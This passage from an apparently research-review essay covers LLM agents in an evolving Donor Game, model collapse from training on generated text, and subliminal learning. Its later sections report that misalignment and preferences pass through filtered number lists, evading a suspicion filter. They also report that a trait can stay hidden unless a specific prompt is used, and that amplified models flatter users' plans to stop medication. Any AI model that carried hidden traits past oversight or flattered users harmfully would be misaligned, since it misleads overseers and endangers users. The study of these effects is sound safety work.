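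The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and were told to modify this advice into strategies of their own. After ten generations, cooperation had risen on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it had fallen with GPT-4o in all five runs.

Claude did not succeed in every run either. It failed in two runs, where the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, and succeeded in three, where it gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a group is bound to stop cooperating, though five runs are too few to be sure. If they are right, early differences between groups persist because there are two possible end points, as in the moon model.

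Selection operated, since half of the agents left no strategies behind, but it is less clear whether it produced the rise. In six generations of Claude's best run, and two of GPT-4o's, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Transmission may therefore have made Claude's strategies more generous and GPT-4o's less generous, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and propose testing newcomers against a fixed group of other agents.

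Choosing the survivors at random would be another useful control. If cooperation still rose among Claude agents, the newcomers' own dispositions would be enough to explain the rise. Heritability is hard to measure in this design because every newcomer in a generation reads the same six strategies. Giving each newcomer only one survivor's strategy would show whether differences between parents reappear in their offspring.

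Claude's strategies also became more elaborate. One from the first generation opened with a donation of 40 per cent and then based its donations on the recipient's recent record. One from the tenth opened with 62 per cent and added weighted averages, caps, penalties and a bonus for the final 14 per cent of rounds. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be, so the bonus rule could never take effect and selection could not have favoured it for its results. It may have been passed on with useful rules, or the instruction to modify earlier advice may have encouraged the model to add more.

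## Experiments that train models on their own output

The agents in the Donor Game read each other's strategies, but their weights stayed the same. Training a new model on text that an older one wrote does change the new model's weights, and a developer can repeat the process with the new model's output. Over many generations, models trained this way tend to lose diversity and rare content, which researchers call model collapse.

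### How the loss compounds

The founding result comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In outline, the loop runs like this:

1. A model that learned from human writing generates a finite set of texts.
2. By chance, some rare content appears in that set less often than it should, or not at all.
3. A developer trains the next model on the set, and that model learns nothing about the content the set lacks.
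4. The next model generates a set of its own, which can lose more rare content but cannot recover what the first set lost.

Suppose a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 texts to train the next. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) that the first set doesn't contain the phrase. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the phrase has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. A phrase in one text in 100 has an 82 per cent chance, and a phrase in one text in 10 is almost certain to survive.

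Shumailov and colleagues prove that a chain of such exact learners eventually produces only one kind of text. The chance of ending with a particular kind equals its share of the original data. If 60 per cent of the original texts use British spelling and the rest American, about six chains in ten will end up with only British spelling and four with only American. Nothing favours either spelling, so the change is pure drift.

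Real models add two other errors. A model may be too simple to represent its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Larger samples reduce drift but not these errors, which can push every generation in the same direction and so may cause attraction.

In the main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. The model then continued each passage of its training data, and the next generation trained on the continuations. They measured perplexity on real articles, roughly the number of words a model is in effect choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text instead left it 20 to 28 points higher. When the team kept a random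 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the model answered it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The team suspected that such repetition might be causing the collapse, so they penalised repeated phrases, but the models did even worse.

This experiment involved more than drift, because the models generated their continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text, instead of sampling at random. Beam search probably helps explain why later generations produced more of the sequences to which the original model gave high probability. Later generations also produced some sequences that the original model would never have produced.

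### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight meanings of the term:

1. a catastrophic rise in the model's error on real data;
2. any rise in that error compared with training on real data alone;
3. an error that keeps growing without limit;
4. a loss of variance, until the outputs are nearly identical;
5. a change in how much a model gains from more training data;
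6. the disappearance or blurring together of whole categories in the data;
7. the disappearance of rare content;
8. the appearance of content that real data do not contain.

These meanings can conflict. In one study of generated images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The research team called this collapse, in effect using the second meaning. Another team, using the third, concluded from the same graph that the models had not collapsed.

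Schaeffer and colleagues find similar shifts within the work of Shumailov's team. Part of the team's theory concerns repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a set of numbers, drawing an equally large set from the curve, and fitting a new curve to that set. The expected distance from the original curve grows without limit, and the curve's width shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the growing distance to the random wandering of the curve's centre, rather than to the narrowing. With 100 numbers per generation, the root-mean-square distance of the centre from its starting point after 100 generations is one original standard deviation.

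Averages over many runs can also hide what happens in individual runs. In this example, the average variance over all possible runs never changes, because each estimate of the variance is unbiased. Yet the variance shrinks toward zero in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers cannot afford to train a large model many times.

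Schaeffer and colleagues object most strongly to the common assumption in this research that developers discard their data after each generation and train only on the latest model's output. Developers more often add new data to old, which avoids the worst outcomes. Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare content a real threat. The fourth and seventh meanings of model collapse matter most for the Darwinian question, because selection needs variation to act on.

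### What drift and attraction predict

Some researchers attribute collapse to drift and others to attraction. Across repeated runs of the same chain, drift leads to different end points, while attraction leads to the same one.

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets the shrinking diversity of language models as drift. Rare words vanish from the training text by chance and cannot return. In Gilestro's simplest simulation, a learner reproduces the frequencies in a sample of its parent's output, which is mathematically identical to the Wright-Fisher process, the standard model of genetic drift. If diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, on average a fraction (1 − 1/n)^t of it remains after t generations with n samples each.

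Gilestro then measured how far trained neural networks depart from this formula. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. A network that draws handwritten digits favoured its most common forms and lost diversity faster. It began with thirty kinds of digit, counting differences in stroke thickness, and after fifteen generations drew only one blurred shape. Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding a single adjustable bias to the drift model. Such a bias is attraction in the narrow sense, so his networks showed both drift and attraction.

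Other papers emphasize attraction. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) argues that text in these loops slowly adapts to the preferences of models, a change people usually take for drift. *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (Smith, Kirby and colleagues, 2024), which appeared two months after Shumailov's paper, connected the loop to research on cultural evolution. Griffiths, one of its coauthors, had proved with Kalish that chains of Bayesian learners converge to their prior.

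Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply that framework to language models. They treat a model's built-in leanings as its prior and argue that repeated learning from model output magnifies even slight ones. Their experiments with several models are consistent with this, but they assume that a model reading examples in its prompt behaves like a Bayesian learner. The models learned only from prompts, with their weights fixed, so the experiments do not show that training has the same effect.

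Some of the pull comes from software settings, regardless of what the model has learned. Developers often generate text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two wordings with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and each new model learns the proportions in its training text exactly. At a temperature of 0.8, the rarer wording falls to 6 per cent after one generation, 3 per cent after two and 1.4 per cent after three. Every run would lose the same wording, so the result would look like attraction even though the learners have no preference.

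### Ten generations from one base model

Guo and colleagues trained two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on their own output. Each model has about seven billion weights. They started from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran every condition five times with different random seeds.

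In this design, only text passes from one generation to the next. Any trait the text does not carry returns to the base model's default, and changes do not build up in the weights, where they could mix with changes in the text. The drawback is that the design does not represent cases where developers keep training the same model, which would inherit both kinds of change.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared restarting each generation from the base model with continuing from the previous generation, using a model with 1.6 billion weights. After three generations, the diversity and perplexity of the model's text were about the same under both designs, and they stayed level in the continued chain up to the fifth generation. This is reassuring, but it comes from one small model and few generations.

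Guo and colleagues were most interested in compositionality, meaning that sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. For example, a sentence about Mary giving John a book is similar in both meaning and structure to one about a teacher giving a student a prize. For many pairs of sentences, the team measured the distance in meaning (who did what to whom) and the distance in grammatical structure, then calculated the correlation between the two. The average correlation for collections of human writing is 0.43.

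The models also translated new kinds of sentences into a logical notation, which tests whether a model can combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. A third measure was the share of regular forms, such as "walked", that the models used for a set of verbs. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, random 70% kept | Generation 10, best 70% kept |
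|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Correct translations into logic | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting value. Verb forms became steadily more regular. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. The number of different words halved, from 28,412 to 14,209.

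Drift cannot explain most of these changes. By Gilestro's formula, with each passage counted as one sample, ten generations of drift would remove only about 0.02 per cent of the diversity. Drift can eliminate very rare words, which may account for part of the shrinking vocabulary. But it could hardly raise the share of regular verb forms from 62 to 87 per cent, and certainly not by nearly the same amount in all five runs. The runs ended with 85 to 89 per cent regular forms and with compositionality between 0.29 and 0.33.

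Those runs started from the same text, however, so they might have stayed close together without any attractor. Stronger evidence comes from chains that started from an artificial corpus with perfectly regular grammar. Their compositionality score fell from 0.52 to 0.33, and the gap between the two kinds of chain shrank from 0.11 to 0.02. If the gap shrank at a constant rate, each generation preserved about 84 per cent of it. In this one comparison, a difference in the text was strongly heritable from one generation to the next, but most of it had disappeared after ten generations.

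The chains had probably not reached their final state, so the figure of 0.31 is a point on the way to the attractor. Compositionality was still falling by about 0.02 per generation at the end. Guo and colleagues estimate in one place that LLaMA-2-7B would come within 5 per cent of its end point by generation 17, and in another that this would take 25 to 30 generations.

Guo and colleagues base their explanation of the rise and fall on experiments with people. When learners pass on an artificial language without having to communicate in it, the language becomes easier to learn until it can no longer express much. Guo and colleagues suggest that the same pressure first tidies the models' sentences and then removes useful structure. They regard the initial rise as the critical evidence because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only decline. The steady amplification that Ren and colleagues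 describe does not predict the later reversal.

The rise may only reflect the models cleaning up inconsistencies in the original text. The regular corpus, which had no inconsistencies, was meant to rule this out. Its compositionality still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, no more than the spread among runs at the end. I find the evidence for the fall much stronger than for the rise.

Temperature had a clear effect here too. After ten unfiltered generations, compositionality was 0.37 at a temperature of 1, 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.24 at 0.5. The result after ten generations thus depends on how the developer generates the text as well as on the model.

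### When every text uses the same random numbers

Liu and Han found a different reason models can collapse quickly. To pick a word, the widely used program vLLM assigns a random number to every word in the model's vocabulary, then chooses the word with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher supplies one seed (the number that starts the random generator) for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same positions. A word that gets a very small number is then chosen in many unrelated texts.

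If the researcher uses that seed again in the next generation, the same words are lucky again. Liu and Han give a formula for the share of texts in which a word of probability p wins when its random number is x:

share = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose a word has a probability of 10 per cent and gets the random number 0.1. It is then chosen in 41 per cent of texts. If the next model learns this share exactly and the word gets the same number, it is chosen in 86 per cent of texts, and in 98 per cent the generation after. With new random numbers each time, the word's expected share would stay the same.

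The team trained eight models with one to four billion weights each on their own output and measured the share of four-word sequences that occurred only once. When StableLM-2-1.6B used the same seed for every text in every generation, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When all texts in a generation shared a seed but the seed changed between generations, the share ended at 0.95. Seven of the eight models lost diversity quickly with the reused seed, and those seven all kept a share of at least 0.98 when each text had its own seed.

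Reusing a random seed complicates the test for drift and attraction. Two runs that reuse the same seed would converge on the same phrases, which would look like attraction, but another seed would favour different phrases. The end point would therefore reflect the random numbers more than the model's dispositions. Repeating a chain tests for attraction only if the runs are independent.

The phrases do eventually become part of the weights, which makes them heritable. One phrase, which began as an accident of sampling, had spread to every text of the StableLM-2-1.6B chain by the third generation. When Liu and Han had that generation's model write with a separate seed for each text, 46 per cent of its texts still opened with the phrase.

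Even with separate seeds, all eight models degraded. Five changed slowly, and their perplexity rose by between 33% and about 100% over three generations. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B wrote jumbled words in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third, but its diversity score stayed near 1 because its outputs all differed from one another. Diversity, the usual measure of collapse, can therefore stay high while a trait decays.

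### A filter that held the trait in place

Guo and colleagues also tested whether selection could counter the pull. After each generation, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored every passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. The team trained the next generation only on the best-scoring 70 per cent. After ten generations, compositionality was 0.48 with this filter. Keeping a random 70 per cent gave 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.31 without any filter.

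The random filter shows that the smaller training set did not cause the difference. The models' tendency to change the text was the same in all conditions, so the likely cause is selection among passages. Passages that communicate well seem to be more compositional on average, and selecting them restored roughly as much compositionality in each generation as rewriting removed. In the Price equation, this would be a positive selection term offsetting a negative transmission term, although the experiment did not measure the two terms separately.

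Selection slowed other changes but did not stop them. Regular verb forms rose from 62 to 71 per cent, and vocabulary fell by about a fifth. Compositionality peaked at 0.51 in the fifth generation and then fell slightly. When the team lowered the temperature to 0.5, which strengthens the pull toward common wording, the same filter kept compositionality at only 0.39.

Compositionality had reached 0.47 by generation 3 without any filter. The filter mainly kept it from falling again, so the result is not evidence of cumulative selection. A useful next experiment would remove the filter after ten generations. If the models' own tendencies still have an effect, compositionality should start to fall.

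The score came from LLaMA-2-13B, which never trained on the chain's output, so the standard stayed fixed while the text changed. LLaMA-2-13B is from the same family as LLaMA-2-7B and might have favoured text like its own, but Flan-T5-XL, a scorer from another family, produced almost the same result, 0.47. A chain in which each generation scored its own output would have no fixed standard. Gilestro simulated an extreme version of this, in which agents earned points only for agreeing with one another, and the population settled on a poor solution. He notes that this outcome follows from the rule itself, which rewards agreement.

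As in AlphaEvolve, people decided what counted as success, and a different test could have preserved a different trait. Guo and colleagues also note that scoring passages differs from conversation, in which a listener who doesn't understand can ask again.

### Larger and newer models

Guo and colleagues list as limitations the size of their models and the unproven assumption that fine-tuning matches Bayesian learning. Both models date from 2023, and the compositionality results cover only English. Mistral-7B ended at 0.34 without a filter and 0.47 with one, much like LLaMA-2-7B, so the pattern is not limited to one model.

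Whether bigger models resist collapse is unsettled. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that larger models are more prone to amplifying it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) likewise reports that earlier studies found more collapse with larger models and data sets, contrary to the usual expectation that scale improves performance. Shumailov and colleagues mention that a model with more capacity can learn the errors in its training text as faithfully as everything else, which may explain this. Better copying would then preserve errors along with useful content.

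In a 2025 study, Kazdan and others fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on its own output. Liu and Han examined the study's code and found that it sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with the same seeds, so each batch contained 64 copies of every text it produced. In the data released for one generation, three quarters of the entries were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. The next model trained on those copies as if they were separate samples, though Liu and Han do not claim that this changed the study's conclusions.

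Newer work also tries to choose the generated data more carefully. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tracks which skills a model gains and loses as it trains on generated exercises to decide what data to construct next. Its examples include Llama-3-8B, and it reports stable improvement on several sets of reasoning problems. As with the quality filter, the direction of change depends on a standard the developer supplies.

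## Experiments that follow one trait through a chain of models

Guo and colleagues measured properties of whole collections of text, such as how regular the grammar was. Other researchers give one model a single odd preference, such as a fondness for owls, and check how much of the preference remains in that model's descendants. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the preference reaches the next model through text that never mentions it.

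### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, in its system prompt (standing instructions) that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They had this teacher continue 30,000 short lists of numbers, discarded replies that were not in the required format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those lists without the owl prompt. When they asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

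The same thing happened with four other animals and five kinds of tree. Numbers from a teacher that had no system prompt or preferred a different animal did not have this effect, so the change depended on which teacher generated the numbers.

Misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers to innocent questions, can pass in this way too. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it misaligned. They had this model write number lists and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the figure was about 8 per cent, even though they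 had discarded wrong answers and anything that another model flagged as suspicious.

Hidden references to owls are unlikely to explain the effect. A language model that tried to identify the teacher's trait from the data did no better than chance. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order matters. When the team put the training data into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preference did not change. Training on a text can therefore pass on a trait that including the same text in a prompt does not.

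Transfer also depends on whether the teacher and student come from the same base model. It worked reliably when they did and mostly failed otherwise. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but according to an OpenAI developer, they started from the same weights. Some traits do not pass even with a shared base. Qwen2.5-7B, a downloadable model, passed on a love of cats or eagles but not of kangaroos or leopards.

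### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains both the transfer and its main limit. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, θ. One small training step moves the teacher to θ + εd, where ε is a small number and d is the direction that lowers some loss, for example one that is low when a model favours owls. For simplicity, let the model output a single number f(x) for each input x, and let g(x) list how strongly that output responds to a change in each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ε g(x)·d, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

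The student now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. By ordinary calculus, its weights move in the direction

u = 2ε × average of [g(x)·d] g(x)

The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is therefore

u·d = 2ε × average of [g(x)·d]²

A square cannot be negative, so for small enough steps the student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's step. If the overlap is above zero, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss, which makes the student favour owls slightly more. The inputs x appear only inside the average, so they can be anything, including lists of numbers.

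If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to owls. The student then takes nearly the same training step as it would if it were imitating the teacher from before the owl training.

The guarantee covers one tiny training step by a student that sees the teacher's exact outputs, but real students take many steps on filtered samples of text. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested many steps on a small network that Cloud and colleagues had designed. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

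In 100 runs, students that had never trained on digits recognised 55 per cent of them on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The overlap was positive at 78 per cent of steps but averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the students matched the extra outputs just as well. In this network, at least, a slight but persistent pull toward the teacher explains the whole effect.

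### Low-rank fine-tuning

Language models are harder to analyse, and researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on one common training method. A model stores its weights in large tables. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a table W₀, while low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, leaves W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B is a tall table with r columns, A is a wide table with r rows, and α scales the correction. The number r is called the rank. With a rank of 8, the method trains 64,000 numbers for a table of 4,000 by 4,000 entries instead of 16 million, and the correction can change the table in only eight independent directions.

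Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank for Qwen2.5-7B. The preference for cats passed best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect faded at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank.

They also found that the effect depends on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt calls the model "Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Students that trained and took the test with this prompt named the wolf in up to 50 per cent of answers, against 9 per cent for the untrained model. With an empty prompt at the test, the figure never rose above about 13 per cent. Applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for the traits they tested. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable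 way for behaviour to spread.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they see low rank as part of the mechanism. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A system prompt about loving cats shifts these in a fairly constant direction, and adding the shift without the prompt has much the same effect. Researchers call such a shift a steering vector. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher but kept the prompt, students picked up almost none of the preference. Students that did acquire the preference had learned a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect.

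This account helps explain which traits pass. The team tried 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The account also suggests why traits don't pass to a student with a different base model. Each model represents cats in its own way, so the traces the shift leaves in the numbers have little effect on another model.

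Blank and colleagues also shifted teachers' activations in a random direction while the teachers wrote numbers. Students learned these meaningless shifts too, though more weakly and less consistently under full fine-tuning. The researchers therefore think that full fine-tuning weakens the transfer until it no longer shows in behaviour, but they concede that the shift does not explain the whole effect.

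The two teams agree that in open language models of four to eight billion weights, preferences have passed through numbers only with low-rank training. Low rank cannot be necessary in general, because the theorem does not require it and the digit experiment trained all of its network's weights. Cloud's strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish the details of that service. It matters little for inheritance whether we call this dependence on low rank an artifact or a mechanism. Developers use low-rank fine-tuning widely, and traits may pass this way wherever they do. The experiments give little reason to expect the same when developers train all of a large model's weights.

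### Ten generations of owls

One round of training a student model on a teacher's outputs cannot show whether a trait lasts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated this round ten times in each of three lineages. They made the first teachers by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short exchanges praising owls. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and a filter kept only replies made up of digits and punctuation. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists, and this student wrote the lists for training the next one. All fine-tuning was low-rank, with a rank of 16.

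At every generation, the team asked 20 questions that call for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. A human annotator who did not know where the answers came from agreed with the count on all 340 answers checked. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

They also measured the trait in the models' activations. For each lineage, they found the direction in which owl training had shifted the activations of the other two lineages' teachers. They then measured how far each model in the lineage had moved from the base model in that direction. The table gives averages across the three lineages, in per cent. The internal measure is from layer 24 of 28.

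| Measure | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming owls, default system prompt | 100 | 55.6 | 21.1 |
| Answers naming owls, empty system prompt | 80 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Internal shift relative to the teacher, default prompt | 100 | 75 | 57.5 |

The largest drop came at the first step, probably because it was the only one in which the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. After that, the decline was slow and became slower. On average, each generation kept 86 per cent of the previous one's owl rate up to generation five and 93 per cent from there to generation ten. For the internal shift, the figures were 95.5 and 98.5 per cent.

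Vo and colleagues cannot tell whether the owl rate is heading for zero. A curve that levels off at 23 per cent fits the ten points slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the points are too few and too noisy to rule out either. A chain of Bayesian learners with the base model's expectations would eventually return to those expectations, which do not seem to include owls. The internal shift shows no clear floor either, but if it keeps following the curve that fits it so far, it would still be at 45 per cent of the teacher's value after 100 generations.

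With an empty system prompt, the generation-ten students never named owls, although the internal shift was still positive on every question. This is weak evidence on its own, because the models had also moved in a direction unrelated to owls, which the team built from two sets of dolphin prompts. As a stronger test, the team added a student's entire shift to the activations of the unmodified base model. At the highest strength the team reports, the base model named owls in 21 per cent of answers with the default prompt and 19 per cent with the empty one. Shifts from a lineage without owl training had no such effect.

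The preference was therefore still in the weights, but the students expressed it only when given the prompt used in their training. A developer who tested them without that prompt would have concluded that the trait had died out. Nobody has tested whether a model that never names owls under any prompt can pass the preference on.

### Equal preferences, unequal data

The team fixed one lineage's seed in advance and chose the other two because their teachers produced a lot of usable data, so the three lineages are not a random sample. The team trained eight teachers by the same recipe, changing only the random seed. All eight named owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent, because some teachers often answered with words. The decay rates from these three lineages may therefore not hold for a typical teacher.

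The amount of data matters a great deal. The least productive teacher left only 444 usable lists, and its lineage never clearly took up the preference. When the team cut a productive teacher's data to 444 lists, its students named owls in 4 per cent of answers, against 37 per cent for a student that had trained on all of them. (These figures come from a different set of questions from those in the table.)

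A strong preference can even hinder its own transmission. The team trained two more teachers with larger corrections to the weights, and owls appeared in 83 and 72 per cent of their sampled number lists. The filter removed most of their output, and their first students named owls in 2 per cent of answers or none. A filter meant to keep a trait out of the data may thus favour the teachers that express it least there. The three main lineages are too few to confirm this.

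### What selection would need

Eigen's condition for a favoured variant to persist gives a first estimate of the selection needed to maintain the owl preference. If we treat the preference as one unit that survives each step with probability 0.86, models that have it persist only if they leave more than 1/0.86, or 1.16, times as many successors as models without it. A developer would have to train about 116 successors from owl models for every 100 from the same number of other models. With a probability of 0.93, an advantage of 1.08 is enough. These advantages are modest, but the step from the teacher to the first student would need 1.8.

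The analogy is loose, mainly because 0.86 is not a chance of survival. No student in these lineages lost the preference outright. The owl rate shrank a little with each generation on average, much as Jenkin thought blended traits would fade. Selection would have to act on differences in how strongly models show the preference.

Suppose the models of one generation name owls in 40 per cent of answers on average, and each student keeps 86 per cent of its teacher's rate. To hold the average at 40 per cent, a developer must choose teachers that average 46.5 per cent. If the developer chooses the half of the models that name owls most often, the rates across the whole generation need a standard deviation of about eight points, since the upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

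The experiment shows no sign of differences that large. The first students of the three lineages scored 53, 58 and 55 per cent, and with 60 answers each, chance alone produces a spread of about six points. The lineage that scored highest at generation one scored lowest at generation ten, so any differences did not visibly persist.

The required advantage would also change as the decay slows, and would disappear if the owl rate has a floor. Someone must be able to see the trait to select for or against it, and users who ran these models with an empty prompt would have no reason to prefer one over another. Each teacher had only one student, so the experiment measures how well the trait passes on but does not test selection.

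### Traits that the text shows openly

The training text usually shows at least some of the traits a developer would care about. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied seven such traits: a blissful, mystical tone, misaligned advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, flattery, pessimism about Nvidia's share price, and contempt for humanity. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a few examples of one trait and had it answer open questions about everyday problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation on 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100.

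Most traits held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the blissful tone stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles. Since each cycle restarted from the original model, the text must have carried nearly all of the trait. This suggests that open text passes on a trait more faithfully than filtered numbers do, although the two experiments measured different things.

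Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model. This happened in 12 of 270 runs in which the models wrote documents instead of answers. When the models wrote answers, amplification happened mostly in runs that used only a few dozen answers per cycle, and small changes could reverse it. For example, the optimistic model's optimism grew when it had trained on 24 starting examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

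The team then repeated the amplifying runs with new random seeds. When they kept the first trained model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. When they retrained that model too, only one of 170 did, partly because the retrained model often did not show the trait at all. The increase in hopelessness returned in two thirds of the repeats that kept the first model, but the other increases look more like drift in small samples than a steady pull.

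Amplification usually damaged the text. One optimistic model reached nearly the maximum score by answering mostly in emojis. Flattery was an exception, because some models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

The results changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely. Developers use methods like this to adapt models to users' tastes. The team always marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and trained the same model further in each cycle. The blissful tone and the optimism grew in most runs, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misaligned advice hardly grew at all. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became very short. When the team restarted from the original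 model in each cycle, the growth mostly disappeared.

Nobody in this experiment chose between models or favoured a particular trait, so the growth belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The growth differs from attraction toward a form that all receivers share, because DPO exaggerated whichever trait the lineage began with. In one test, Roe and colleagues kept training a single model on its own documents without preferences, and no trait grew, so continued training alone was not sufficient. But a developer who keeps updating the same model on user feedback could unintentionally make flattery grow in the same way if users reward it.

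### Copying or reconstruction?

Subliminal learning has features of both copying and reconstruction. The student must start from the same weights as the teacher, so the result depends on the receiver, as in reconstruction. But the base model never named owls, and students of owl-loving and eagle-loving teachers end up different. The particular preference must therefore come from the teacher, which makes it heritable by Henrich and Boyd's test.

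The finer details of a trait often change as it passes between models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on several kinds of data from teachers that each favoured one of 30 colours, animals or cities, using five base models. They measured how much more likely each of the 30 possible answers became. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those it came from the same group, such as another shade of red. When the teacher favoured vermilion, the probability of "red" rose more than 50,000-fold relative to a control student, that of "scarlet" about 500-fold and that of "vermilion" by less than a fifth. Claidière and colleagues described something similar in people, who agree much more about what red is than about what crimson is.

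A teacher's attitude can also get lost. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-lovers named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-haters in 39 per cent, against 8 per cent for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of cat-haters almost never named a cat, while the third did so in 60 per cent of answers. Students copied the attitude better for the colour crimson, which was the favourite in 65 per cent of answers from students whose teacher loved it and in 3 per cent from students whose teacher hated it.

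The transfer of preferences therefore looks more like reconstruction, as with the student's spelling in the lecture. The numbers seem to pick out a concept that the base model already has, and the student model expresses it in its own way. If the model's representation of raccoons is too weak for a shift to bring out, this would also explain why a preference for raccoons did not transfer.

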